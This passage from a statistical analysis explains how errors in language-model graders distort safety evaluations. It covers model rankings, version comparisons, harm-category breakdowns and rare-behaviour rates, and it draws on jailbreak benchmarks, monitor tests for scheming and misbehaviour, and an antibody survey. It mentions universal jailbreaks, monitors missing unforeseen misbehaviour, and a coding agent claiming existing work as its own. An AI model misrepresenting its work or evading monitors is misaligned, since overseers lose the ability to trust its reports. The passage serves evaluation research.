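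Familiar wording seems to be only part of the reason graders favour their own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs that graders found about equally predictable, using a ratio that is above 1 when graders favour their own. Among the most predictable quarter of outputs, the ratio was 1.48 on coding problems and 1.03 on health questions. On coding problems, it reached 1.88 for outputs that the graders recognized as their own.

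The medical graders also favoured answers from other models in their own family, about as much as they favoured their own. If safety graders do the same, a developer's own model would favour the developer's old and new versions about equally when grading them. Much of the bias would then cancel in a comparison between those versions, but not in a comparison with another company's model.

### Reversed orders in published results

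Published evaluations seldom report s and f for each model, but a reversal can come to light when researchers score the same test with two graders. Chouldechova and colleagues found one in a 2024 paper by Andriushchenko and colleagues. The figures are the shares of harmful requests on which an attack succeeded:

| Grader | Claude Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 24% | 40% |
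| ChatGPT | 64% | 36% |

Haiku is clearly safer in the first row and clearly less safe in the second. If each grader had a positive J and the same error rates for both models, the two graders would have agreed on the order, apart from chance. At least one grader's error rates must have differed between the models, but we can't tell which grader's from these four numbers.

The same 2024 paper reports a likely mechanism for another model, Claude 2.1. Both graders often mistook its distinctive way of responding safely for harm, and such false positives were rare with other models. This is a difference in f, the kind of difference that matters most when true rates are low.

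Chouldechova and colleagues found that, for one attack, the choice of grader determined whether models could be ranked at all. A grader that looks for fixed phrases put the attack's success rate at 0% for every model, while a more elaborate one gave rates as high as 43%. Grader error can also distort comparisons of attack methods. *A Coin Flip for Safety* points out that an attack may look stronger only because it exploits the grader's false positives.

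*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compares two agents that handled customer-service requests for an airline and a shop. An automatic check of the database provided reference labels by recording whether each request had ended correctly. By these labels, the agents' success rates were nine points apart, but one of four language-model graders ranked them in the opposite order because it penalized a procedural habit that the check ignored. That is a grading error if the evaluation is meant to measure only outcomes, but it may not be if procedure also matters.

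### Why one calibration set for two models can make things worse

An evaluator who applies the Rogan–Gladen correction for grader error may save on human labels by estimating s and f on one model's outputs and using them for both models. The corrected gap is then Δp / J, where Δp is the reported gap. As long as J is positive, this correction cannot change the order of the two models. If the grader has reversed them, the correction makes the wrong gap larger.

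In the example at the start of this section, calibrating on B alone (J = 0.85) gives the correct rate of 10% for B but an estimate of 10.4% for A, whose true rate is 6%. Calibrating on A alone gives the correct rate for A but an estimate of 5.6% for B. A still looks worse in both cases. Recovering both true rates requires using separate grader error rates for each model.

Substituting the decomposition into Δp / J shows that dividing by J largely undoes the shrinking of the true gap but also enlarges the error from Δs and Δf. If the two models are truly equal, the whole observed gap is error, and dividing by J = 0.2 would turn a spurious gap of 3 points into one of 15.

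James Fiedler, in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, proved that no method that relies on one model's labels and assumes constant error can avoid the factor 1/J. Under that assumption Δp = JΔθ, so an estimator has to divide by J to recover the true gap. Even PPI++, which normally gives a poor grader little weight, becomes the Rogan–Gladen formula when an evaluator adapts it to share labels.

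Fiedler then simulated comparisons of two models whose true accuracies differed by 5 points. In one series, he lowered J for both models, keeping it 0.05 higher for the second. The shared correction's 95% intervals contained the true gap too rarely even at moderate values of J, and its bias grew as J fell. In the other series, he held J at 0.3 for the first model and raised it for the second. By the time the difference in J reached 0.3, the shared correction had more bias and worse intervals than no correction at all. With separate labels for each model, PPI++ intervals contained the true gap close to 95% of the time in the first series, and the method's results changed little in the second.

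#### The MMLU-Pro comparisons

Fiedler also tested the methods on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with known answers. Two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. Each grader read a model's reasoning with the final answer removed and judged whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for the test. The table shows Gemma's accuracy lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the grader.

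| Subject | True lead | Uncorrected | Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels only | Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | PPI++, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.2 |
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.7 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.7 |

In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points better, but it appeared 12.7 points worse under the grader's labels and 33.0 points worse after the shared correction. Both 95% intervals were below zero, so an evaluator would have confidently reported the wrong order. The second grader, Gemma 4 31B, also reversed the order, with differences of −11.5 points before the shared correction and −21.8 points after it.

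Mistral Large reversed the comparison mainly because it flagged 25% of Gemma's right answers as wrong but only 1% of Qwen's. The rates for wrong answers were closer, at 35% for Gemma and 40% for Qwen. In the decomposition, the true gap and the difference in s, the share of wrong answers flagged, each lower Gemma's reported error rate by about one point relative to Qwen's. The difference in f, the share of right answers flagged, raises it by 18 points. Together these give a gap of about 16 points, compared with 12.7 on the test questions. The two figures differ because s and f come from the calibration questions.

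The shared correction used Qwen's values, f = 1.2% and J = 0.383. Applying it to Gemma's reported error rate of 30.1% gives a corrected error rate of (30.1 − 1.2) / 0.383, or about 75%. Gemma therefore appeared to answer only 24% of the questions correctly, when it had really answered 77% correctly.

Separate labels for each model removed the confident reversal, but the Rogan–Gladen estimate was still unusable. Its interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points because the grader's J on Gemma's answers was only 0.09. PPI++ put Gemma ahead by 9.0 to 19.5 points, an interval that excludes the true 4.8. Because J is so low, PPI++ gives the grader's labels for Gemma a weight of only about 0.05, so its estimate of Gemma's accuracy comes almost entirely from the calibration questions. Gemma probably happened to do better on that third of the questions than on the rest.

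Mathematics looked much safer before the correction, because J was moderate for both models and the interval for the difference in J included zero. Yet the shared correction turned a near tie into a significant 8.9-point lead for Qwen. When two models are nearly equal, a difference in the grader's error rates that is too small to detect in a calibration set can still change which model scores higher.

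The engineering results show how J can hide leniency. Mistral Large flagged fewer of Gemma's wrong answers than of Qwen's (64% against 80%) and also fewer of its right ones (30% against 35%). These differences partly offset each other in J, whose interval again included zero, but both helped Gemma, whose lead grew from a true 1.2 points to 9.3. The uncorrected figure for law was nearly perfect by luck, because Mistral Large overstated each model's accuracy by about 39 points and the two errors cancelled.

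### Before-and-after comparisons

Developers most often compare a model with its own predecessor. Even with the same prompts and grader, this comparison can mislead, because training can change how a model writes as well as how often it fails. Suppose a model fails 5% of the time both before and after a round of training that makes its refusals shorter and more standard. If the example grader's f falls from 6% to 1% as a result, the reported rate drops from 10.2% to 5.5%, and the training appears to have nearly halved the failures. Training that makes refusals longer and more explanatory could raise f and make a model that has improved look worse.

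The comparison of fabricated facts in the GPT-5.5 card may have this problem, since OpenAI suspected that false positives differed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. Even a tiny difference can matter when the behaviour is rare. Suppose both models fabricated facts in 1% of turns and the grader caught 90% of the cases. If the false positive rate f was 0.2% for GPT-5.4 and 0.5% for GPT-5.5, the reported rates would be 1.1% and 1.4%, and GPT-5.5 would seem to fabricate facts about a quarter more often.

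OpenAI checked its method by having GPT-5.4 write new replies to real conversations and comparing them with GPT-5.4's original replies. The rates should have matched because the model was the same, but they did not. This shows that the procedure has a bias, but not whether the bias is the same for GPT-5.5. For coding agents, people also reviewed the flagged cases and sorted them into recurring patterns, such as GPT-5.5 treating existing work as its own. This review makes a real change in behaviour more plausible for coding agents than for fabricated facts.

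#### Successive versions of coding agents

Li measured how often this problem affects real upgrades. The study used 20 pairs of successive agent configurations on 250 software problems and took its reference labels from the programs' own tests. Three language models graded the agents' code. In 32 of the 60 combinations of grader and pair, the grader's error differed detectably between the two configurations. In eight, the grader's labels showed a significant improvement but the test results did not.

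The graders also accepted failed code more often when it came from a more capable agent. If failed code is the positive, s falls as agents improve, which makes the improvement from an upgrade look larger than it is. The same pattern appeared in a follow-up with eight configurations of a different agent system on the same problems. One suspected cause was the agent's closing message, which might lead graders to accept bad work, but showing them the message had no detectable effect. Li notes that the software tests are also imperfect and that human review of the code is pending.

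Calibrating on the old version raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of that increase is noise. This is because J was so low for some old versions that at least one estimate of J was zero or negative in about a quarter of the resampled data sets.

Li also proves that a comparison can go wrong even when the grader treats both versions alike on every prompt. Suppose a new version stops failing on 30 prompts and starts failing on 20 others. If J is 0.3 on the 30 prompts and 0.8 on the 20, the grader's flags fall by 9 on average and rise by 16, so it reports seven more failures when there are ten fewer. This happens because the grader distinguishes failures from passes much better on the 20 prompts than on the 30.

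#### When the grader changes

Updating the grader creates the same problem. If a developer compares an old model's published rate with a new model's rate from an updated grader, Δs and Δf include every difference between the two graders. The developer can avoid this by running the new grader on the old model's stored outputs, so that any remaining difference in error rates comes from the models' outputs. OpenAI did something similar when it updated HealthBench, its test of health answers, and recalculated earlier models' scores.

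Some teams detect changes in a grader by having it relabel the same human-checked outputs at regular intervals. Li points out that this cannot show how a new model's outputs affect the grader, because the checked outputs stay the same.

#### Human labels for both models

Li recommends having people label the current outputs of both versions on the same tasks. The grader's labels can still reduce the uncertainty, but with 80 labelled tasks they made the interval for the difference only 5% narrower. Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so there are few differences for the grader to detect. If the two versions' results have a correlation of 0.7 and the grader's errors are independent, grader labels that would add as much precision as 100 extra human labels to an estimate of a single rate add only as much as 30 to an estimate of the difference between two rates.

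When failures are rare, people can save work by reading only the outputs the grader flags for each model. In this section's first example, a test with 1,000 outputs per model would produce about 139 flags for A and 135 for B. Careful readers would confirm about 54 of A's flags and 90 of B's, which restores the correct order with a statistically significant gap. To show that the false-positive rate f differs between the models (9% against 5%), people would have to check about 630 harmless outputs from each. People who read only the flagged outputs won't see the failures the grader missed, but unequal sensitivity s could still reverse the order only if s for B were less than 60% of s for A.

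## Can a breakdown by category be trusted?

A breakdown by category compares one model's failure rates on different subjects. In most safety tests the prompt determines the category, so every answer to a request about weapons counts under weapons. In studies of real conversations, the prompts aren't sorted beforehand, so the grader chooses a category for each output. Grader error distorts both kinds of breakdown because s and f vary with the subject. When the grader chooses the category, it also puts some outputs in the wrong one.

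### When the prompt fixes the category

Suppose a model fails on 10% of prompts in each of two equally large categories, hate and weapons. The grader catches 90% of the failures in both. It wrongly flags 10% of the harmless answers about hate, perhaps because many quote slurs, and none of the harmless answers about weapons. An evaluator with too few human labels to split by category estimates a single false positive rate of 5% and uses it to correct the failure rates for both categories.

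| | Hate | Weapons | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Reported rate | 18% | 9% | 13.5% |
| Corrected with the pooled f of 5% | 15.3% | 4.7% | 10% |
| Corrected with each category's own f | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The pooled correction gives the right average but the wrong rate for each category. It subtracts too little from hate and too much from weapons, then divides both by a J of 0.85, which widens the gap between them from 9 points to 10.6. The corrected rates make the model appear to fail more than three times as often on hate as on weapons, although the true rates are equal.

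Even the average is correct only because the human labels are split equally between the two categories. If four fifths of the harmless labels had come from the hate category, the pooled f would be 8% and the corrected average would be 6.7%.

### Comparing models within a category

Now add a second model that fails on 20% of prompts in both categories, and let the grader treat the two models alike.

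| | Hate | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (true rate 10% in both) | 18% | 9% |
| Model B (true rate 20% in both) | 26% | 18% |

The breakdown ranks the models correctly within each category. The grader has the same false positive rate f for both models in a given category, so f cancels when they are compared, and the reported gap in category c is J_c(θ_A − θ_B). The false positive rate does not cancel in comparisons between categories, because f is different for hate and weapons. Model A's score on hate equals model B's on weapons, even though B fails on weapons twice as often as A fails on hate.

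Choi and colleagues reported average attack success rates for five harm categories, from 40.7% for self-harm and dangerous advice to 47.6% for hate and discrimination. They suggest that current models are worse at refusing discriminatory content. A grader whose flagging rate was seven points higher for answers about hate, both harmful and harmless, would produce the same gap. Their grader disagreed with people on 17% of jailbreak responses, but they published that figure only for all categories combined.

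Comparing models gives firmer evidence. GPT-5.4's rate was 31.1% on self-harm, about ten points better than the ten-model average, and 54.4% on hate, about seven points worse. A grader that was strict about hate would have raised the other models' rates too, so strictness alone doesn't easily explain why GPT-5.4 was better than average on self-harm and worse on hate.

### GPT-5.5's score on hate

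GPT-5.5's reported violation rate on hate was 13.2%, its third worst of nine categories. OpenAI attributed this rate to the permitted translation requests described in the first section, but did not publish a corrected figure. If GPT-5.5's true rate was 5.7%, the rate reported for GPT-5.4, the grader must have wrongly flagged about 8% of the harmless answers, and hate would move from third worst to sixth worst.

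The error also spoiled the comparison between the two models within the category. GPT-5.4 scored much better on hate, perhaps because it refused translations that GPT-5.5 carried out. If so, the grader's f was higher for GPT-5.5, and restricting the comparison to one category would not have made it reliable.

### Published error rates by category

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that graders' accuracy varies with the subject of the request, but few evaluations publish s and f for each category. FAR.AI, a safety research organization, publishes them for five domains in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which tested leading models against combinations of known jailbreak techniques. Its grader combines three scores from GPT-5.4 mini, and people labelled 600 responses to check the grader. The last two columns of the table below apply the measured error rates to a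 jailbreak that works on 10% of requests and to one that always works.

| Domain | Jailbreaks missed | Harmless answers flagged | Reported rate, true rate 10% | Reported rate, true rate 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 20 of 60 (33%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 6.7% | 67% |
| Chemistry | 8 of 42 (19%) | 5 of 66 (8%) | 14.9% | 81% |
| Cyber | 5 of 44 (11%) | 0 of 92 (0%) | 8.9% | 89% |
| Explosives | 14 of 52 (27%) | 1 of 85 (1%) | 8.4% | 73% |
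| Radiological and nuclear | 11 of 48 (23%) | 2 of 91 (2%) | 9.7% | 77% |

If the true rate were 10% in every domain, the measured rate for chemistry would be more than twice that for biology. The last column matters for the leaderboard's main result, which counts "universal" jailbreaks. A jailbreak counts as universal in a domain if the grader marks it as successful on at least 75% of 72 requests. If the grader misses a third of successes in biology, and the misses are independent, a jailbreak that works on every biology request would count as universal less than one time in ten. A jailbreak that works on every cyber request would almost always count as universal in that domain.

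When Timm and colleagues tried random combinations, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had universal jailbreaks in every domain except biology. Some of the apparent safety in biology may be due to an insensitive grader. The grader can't miss every successful attack, though, because ten expert-built jailbreaks met the threshold in biology against the older Grok 4.3.

The same grader's miss rate varied much less between models than between domains. It missed 24.7% of successful jailbreaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% on Grok 4.3, the only two models with any successful jailbreaks in the labelled sample. Timm and colleagues conclude that grader error does not affect their comparison of models. Their figures support this conclusion for those two models, but do not support a similar conclusion about comparing domains.

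#### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons is an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 24 prompts in each of eleven hazard categories, first plainly and then inside jailbreak attacks. Under attack, the reported rates ranged from 14.8% for child sexual exploitation to 22.7% for intellectual property.

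In a check against human labels, the grader missed 16.4% of violating responses and flagged 37.9% of harmless ones. Its false positive rate must have been far lower in the benchmark itself, because no hazard's reported violation rate reached 23%. Even so, modest variation in the false positive rate between hazards could produce the whole spread in reported rates. If every hazard had a true violation rate of 10% and the grader missed 16.4% of violations in each, false positive rates ranging from 7% to 16% would be enough.

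Maple and colleagues warn that the grader's error may vary by hazard. Their human labels cover 859 responses, but those responses came from only 15 prompts, an average of one or two per hazard. Labels from so few prompts can't show how the grader behaves across a whole hazard category.

The way they chose prompts may add to the differences. They kept prompts for which the grader had flagged answers from at least two of 12 models, and preferred those with the highest number of safe answers. Suppose all 12 answers to a prompt are harmless and the grader's mistakes are independent. The chance of at least two false flags is then about 12% if the false positive rate f is 5%, but only 0.6% if f is 1%. Hazards where the grader is too strict may therefore contain more prompts that trigger false positives.

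The definition of a violation also differs between hazards. In nine of them, a response violates the standard if it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable or gives actionable help. For privacy and sexual content, it violates the standard only if it gives actionable help. Even a perfect grader would therefore measure slightly different things in different categories.

#### Agreement scores

Other studies publish an agreement score for each category. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, compared GPT-4o's labels with human ones using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Kappa was 0.71 for harmful instructions and 0.59 for misinformation and conspiracy theories.

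These scores do not show that the grader is worse on misinformation, because kappa depends on the true rate of harmful outputs. The example grader (s = 0.90, f = 0.05) has a kappa of 0.74 when 10% of outputs are harmful and 0.61 when 5% are. A difference in true rates alone could produce a gap about as large as the one in *IndicSafe*. An evaluator needs the two-by-two table for a category to correct that category's rate.

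Raw agreement can be misleading. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models grade the same answers in six languages. One of the models, Command A, gave matching safety verdicts across languages 98.7% of the time on advice in regulated fields such as finance and on automated decisions. Its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09, because it gave nearly every answer the same verdict.

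The choice of grader could also change which category looked worst. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the answers in that group unsafe, explaining that a model should not give such advice, while the other graders were much more lenient. All six graders agreed more closely on violence and crime. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels to show which grader was right, and the disagreement is partly about policy, as it was with GPT-5.5's translations. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that answer from retrieved documents, also found that each grader was more sensitive to some subjects than others, such as hate speech and sexual harassment for WildGuard.

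### When the grader assigns the category

If the grader chooses the category, outputs misplaced from a large category can outnumber the correct ones in a small category. Suppose 9,000 outputs belong to the large category and 100 to the small one. The grader labels 90 of the 100 correctly, but it also puts 2% of the large category, or 180 outputs, into the small one. The small category then has 270 outputs, two thirds of them wrong. It is almost three times its true size, while the large category has shrunk by less than 2%.

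To describe all such leaks at once, write θ_j for the share of outputs that truly belong to category j, and p_i for the share that the grader puts in category i. Let M_ij be the share of category j's outputs that the grader puts in category i. Then

p_i = M_i1 θ_1 + M_i2 θ_2 + … + M_ik θ_k,

or p = Mθ for short, where M is the misclassification matrix. Harmless outputs count as one of the k categories. Each column of M describes what happens to one true category, so it adds up to 1. With only two categories, harmful and harmless, one column holds s and 1 − s, the other holds f and 1 − f, and the equation is the familiar p = sθ + f(1 − θ).

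#### Inverting the matrix

An evaluator who knows M can recover the true shares by inverting it: θ = M⁻¹p. In the example with 9,100 outputs, this gives the small category

(270 − 0.02 × 9,100) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 100

outputs, as it should. But the answer depends heavily on the 2%. If the evaluator estimates the leak at 1.5%, the small category comes out at 151 outputs. At 2.5% it comes out at 49, and at 3% below zero. Measuring a 2% leak to within half a point takes about 3,000 human-labelled outputs from the large category.

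Correcting for grader error can also magnify sampling error when the grader often confuses two categories. Suppose it labels 40% of hate as harassment and 40% of harassment as hate, and gets the other 60% of each right. Correcting the reported shares means inverting the matrix of these rates, which involves dividing by 0.60 − 0.40, or 0.2. A sampling error of 3 points in the reported share of hate then becomes 15 points in the corrected share. The same happens with more categories if the grader can barely tell some of them apart.

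With ten harm categories and a harmless one, the matrix also has 110 separate error rates to estimate, compared with two for a simple harmful-or-harmless grader. Merging categories that the grader confuses reduces this number and makes the inversion more stable. Restricting corrected shares to between 0% and 100% removes impossible answers but adds no information about the error rates.

An evaluator can avoid inverting the matrix by having people read a random sample from each category that the grader reported. If a third of the sampled outputs in the small category belong there, about 90 of its 270 do. Samples from the other categories show how many outputs the grader misplaced. These estimates apply only to the set of outputs the samples came from, because the share of correct labels changes with the mix of categories. The matrix can be reused for a new mix if the grader's error rates stay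 the same.

#### Harmless conversations and severity levels

In ordinary use the largest category is usually "harmless", so mistakes in grading harmless conversations matter most. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 graders on conversations between people and AI companions. Their false positive rates ranged from 3% for a small Qwen model to 90% for Mistral Medium 3, with GPT-5.4 at 26%. If 500 of 10,000 conversations were harmful, a grader with a 26% false positive rate would wrongly flag 2,470 of the other 9,500. More than four fifths of its flags would be wrong, so a breakdown of the flagged conversations by type of harm would mostly describe harmless ones.

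Severity levels are categories too. On the borderline level-3 cases described earlier, OpenAI's monitor for coding agents gave level 3 or higher 69% of the time and level 2 or higher 98.2% of the time. It therefore detected nearly all of these cases but rated about 29% of them level 2.

The monitor also assigns each case a type of misbehaviour. OpenAI removed individual types from the monitor's instructions to imitate misbehaviour that nobody had foreseen. About 95% of the level-3 cases still received at least level 2, but fewer than half received level 3. Human reviewers mainly read levels 3 and 4, so a breakdown by severity could make an unfamiliar problem look mild when people most need to read the cases.

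### What labels for each category cost

To estimate an f of 5% to within two points, an evaluator needs about 460 harmless outputs with human labels. Doing this for each of ten categories with similar false positive rates takes about 4,600. In *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which tests jailbreaks in the form of comics, eight annotators labelled 2,869 outputs across ten harm categories, several models and four types of attack, or about 287 outputs per category. Even if all of them were harmless, an f of 5% would have a 95% margin of ±2.5 points in each category, and ±5 points in each combination of category and attack.

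The margins are even wider with the 600 labels in Timm and colleagues' study. Their grader made no false positives in biology, but with only 20 harmless answers, the 95% interval for f runs from 0% to 16%. The miss rates range from 11% to 33%, but a standard test of whether all five are equal gives a p-value of about 0.11, so the differences could be due to chance. They also changed when reviewers re-examined the disputed labels, with the miss rate for radiological and nuclear requests falling from 34% to 23%.

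#### Partial pooling

An evaluator with few labels per category need not choose between five noisy error rates and a single pooled one. Partial pooling combines them:

estimate = w × (category's own rate) + (1 − w) × (pooled rate), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

Here σ²/n is the sampling variance of the category's own rate, based on n labels, and τ is the standard deviation of the true error rates across categories. With many labels, or true error rates that differ widely, w is close to 1 and the estimate stays close to the category's own rate. With few labels or small differences, the estimate moves towards the pooled rate.

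In Timm and colleagues' data, the miss rates vary somewhat more than sampling error alone would produce, which suggests a τ of about 5.6 points. Each domain's own rate then gets a weight between 0.42 and 0.51. The estimated miss rate falls from 33% to 29% for biology and rises from 11% to 18% for cyber. A jailbreak that always worked in biology would have a reported success rate of about 71% on average, still below the 75% bar.

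Five categories give only a rough estimate of τ. The method also assumes that the evaluator has no reason to expect one category to differ from the others, which may not hold for chemistry. Expert reviewers agreed less about whether the chemistry and explosives requests were clearly harmful, and five of the grader's eight false positives were in chemistry. Pulling chemistry's false positive rate towards the average could hide a real difference. A category with no labels would receive the pooled rate, with a margin of at least ±11 points for the miss rate in this example.

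### The worst of many entries

Readers of a breakdown look first at the worst category, but its rank is also the most likely to be due to error. Suppose a model has a true rate of 10% in each of ten categories, with 200 prompts per category. The grader has the example grader's error rates on average, but f varies between categories with a standard deviation of 3 points. The worst category will typically have a measured rate of about 19%, and the best about 8%. With 20,000 prompts per category, these rates are typically still about 18% and 9%, because more prompts do not remove the differences in f.

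Testing more categories for significant changes raises the chance of a false positive. If a new model is no different from the old one in any of nine independent categories, there is still a 37% chance that at least one shows a significant change at the 5% level. A stricter significance level makes false positives less likely, but it doesn't correct for a grader that is too harsh on one subject.

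OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports tests of whether a monitor could detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning. Results fell sharply in two categories, one called Memory and one on misbehaving agents. Grading probably accounts for much of both declines. In the second category, the whole decline came from a single test, Anti-Scheming.

When OpenAI's staff read the disputed cases in Anti-Scheming, they found that the monitor often flagged behaviour that the test's grader did not count as a failure. In Memory, the monitor often detected the model using a planted hint, but the grader did not count the hint as having changed the final answer. OpenAI concluded that these mismatches might explain much of the decline and dropped both tests until it could improve them.

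Investigating bad entries is sensible, but investigating only those makes the table too favourable, because it can expose false positives but not categories that look safe because the grader missed their failures. Scrutiny can be uneven even among bad entries. GPT-5.5's score on extremism fell from 1.000 to 0.925, the same 7.5-point drop as on hate, but OpenAI explains only the drop on hate in its card.

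People should therefore also read outputs from the good and average categories, including those the grader passed, before the developer trains the model on the worst category. If that category ranks worst because of the grader's false positives, as with GPT-5.5's translations, the training may teach the model to refuse requests that its own policy allows.

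## What can be concluded about rare behaviour?

Some of the behaviours that developers most want to rule out occur in fewer than one output in a thousand. An error of a tenth of a percentage point would go unnoticed in an overall rate of 20%, but it can double a rate of 0.1%. For rare behaviour, it is therefore more useful to express the bias as a fraction of the true rate. Dividing p − θ = f − (1 − s + f)θ by θ gives

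(p − θ) / θ = f/θ − (1 − s + f).

The term in brackets is roughly the share of cases that the grader misses. Missing every case would lower the reported rate by at most 100%. The term f/θ has no such limit, and it doubles each time the true rate halves. If θ and f are both 0.1% and s is 0.90, the relative bias is 1 − 0.101, so the reported rate is 90% too high and about half of the flags are wrong.

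| True rate | f = 0.1%, s = 0.90 | f = 0.1%, s = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about right | 40% too low |
| 0.1% | 90% too high | 50% too high |
| 0.01% | 10.9 times the true rate | 10.5 times the true rate |

Lowering the sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.50 reduces the relative bias by 40 percentage points in every row. This removes nearly all of the bias at a true rate of 1% but makes little difference at 0.01%.

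Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, calculates how selective a flag must be to be right at least half the time. The ratio s/f must reach (1 − θ)/θ, which is 99 at a true rate of 1% and 999 at 0.1%. Pollanen studies the tools that American courts use to predict violence by defendants awaiting trial. At the usual rates of 2% to 5%, those tools would need a ratio of 19 to 49 but achieve about 2 to 6. The example grader has a ratio of 18, so most of its flags are wrong whenever the true rate is below about 5%. Rescaling a grader's scores to look more like probabilities does not help, because it leaves the outputs in the same order.

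### Users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The same equations apply to these figures, although they describe people rather than model outputs.

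OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can considerably change estimates of rare behaviour. It compared the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It did not publish s or f with its estimates.

If f were 0.035% per user, half of the 0.07% would be false positives. If f were zero and the classifier caught only half of the cases, the true rate would be 0.14%. Even a very low error rate per message can produce an f of 0.035% per user, because each message is another chance for a false positive. If a user sends 50 messages a week, one flagged message is enough to count them, and mistakes are independent, then one false positive in every 140,000 messages would produce that rate.

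The message-level figures do not resolve this question. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent, but its figure for users does not include implicit signs.

### The Santa Clara antibody survey

Statisticians had a public argument about the same problem in 2020. For *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues (2020) tested 3,330 residents recruited through Facebook advertisements. Fifty of them, or 1.5%, tested positive. After weighting the sample to resemble the county's population and adjusting for test error, they estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected, 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases. If that many people had been infected, the virus would have killed only 0.12% to 0.2% of those who caught it, well below the 0.5% to 1% researchers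 had estimated elsewhere.

The false positive rate came from 401 blood samples taken before the pandemic, two of which tested positive. That gives an f of 0.5%, with a 95% interval from 0.1% to 1.7%. At 1.7%, 3,330 people who had never been infected would produce about 57 positive tests, more than the 50 in the survey. Bendavid and colleagues acknowledged that their estimate would drop from 2.8% to below 1% if f were above 2.1%.

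Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed the data, treating s, f and the infection rate as unknown. They used 50 positives among 3,330 residents, 2 among 401 known negatives and 103 among 122 known positives. Their 95% interval for the infection rate, before weighting for population, ran from 0% to 1.8%. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020), another reanalysis, also found 0% plausible.

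A revised version of the survey added validation data, with 13 studies of f and three of s. The 13 studies disagreed by more than chance would explain, so Gelman and Carpenter let the error rates vary from study to study. With fairly tight limits on this variation, the interval was 0.1% to 2.1%. With loose limits, its upper end rose to 16%, because three studies were too few to rule out a very low sensitivity. They concluded that the data were compatible with the original claim but also with almost no infections.

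The final version, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), combined 14 assessments of f and estimated it at between 0.3% and 0.8%. The corrected rate before weighting was 1.2%, with an interval of 0.7% to 1.8%, which excludes zero but relies on the combined f applying to the tests in Santa Clara. Recruiting ten times as many residents would have done little to settle the original dispute, because most of the uncertainty came from estimating f with 401 known negatives.

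### How many known negatives it takes

The probability that a grader with false positive rate f makes no mistakes on n harmless outputs is (1 − f)^n, which is close to e^(−fn) when f is small. This probability falls to 5% when fn is about 3. An evaluator who finds no false positives among n outputs known to be harmless can therefore be 95% confident that f is below about 3/n.

OpenAI estimated that its grader would mark 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns as potential harassment. To keep false positives below a tenth of that rate, f must be under 0.0056%. Showing this takes about 54,000 known negatives (3 / 0.000056) with no false positives. One false positive raises the requirement to about 85,000, and two raise it to about 112,000. To have a good chance of passing, the grader's real f must be well below the target. If it is 0.0028%, half the target, the grader still has a 78% chance of at least one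 false positive on 54,000 known negatives.

The next table shows how much depends on f. All its rows are compatible with a reported rate of 0.056%.

| False positive rate | Precision | True rate if s = 0.90 | True rate if s = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.062% | 0.112% |
| 0.0056% | 90% | 0.056% | 0.101% |
| 0.028% | 50% | 0.031% | 0.056% |
| 0.05% | 11% | 0.007% | 0.012% |

If a grader produced no false positives on a thousand harmless outputs, that would only show that f is below 0.3%. This would be a respectable check for most purposes, but it does not rule out any of the rows here.

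### Reading the flagged outputs

Evaluators can avoid most of this work, because only a flagged output can be a false positive. In 100,000 turns, a reported rate of 0.056% means 56 flags, and people can read all of them. The share they confirm is the grader's precision on those turns. Since p × precision equals sθ,

θ = p × precision / s.

If reviewers confirm 28 of the 56 flags, then 0.028% of the turns are both harmful and flagged. Calculating this figure does not require knowing f. Because there are so few cases, the sampling error is still considerable (the 95% interval is about 0.019% to 0.040%), but grading more turns and reading the new flags will reduce it.

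The confirmed rate is a minimum, because it leaves out every case that the grader missed. The true rate is 0.031% if the grader catches 90% of cases (s = 0.90) and 0.28% if it catches 10% (s = 0.10), and reading the 56 flagged turns can't show which is right. So a developer who has read them can say that the model harasses users in at least roughly 0.02% of turns, but needs an estimate of s to set a maximum.

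#### Sensitivity from 21 transcripts

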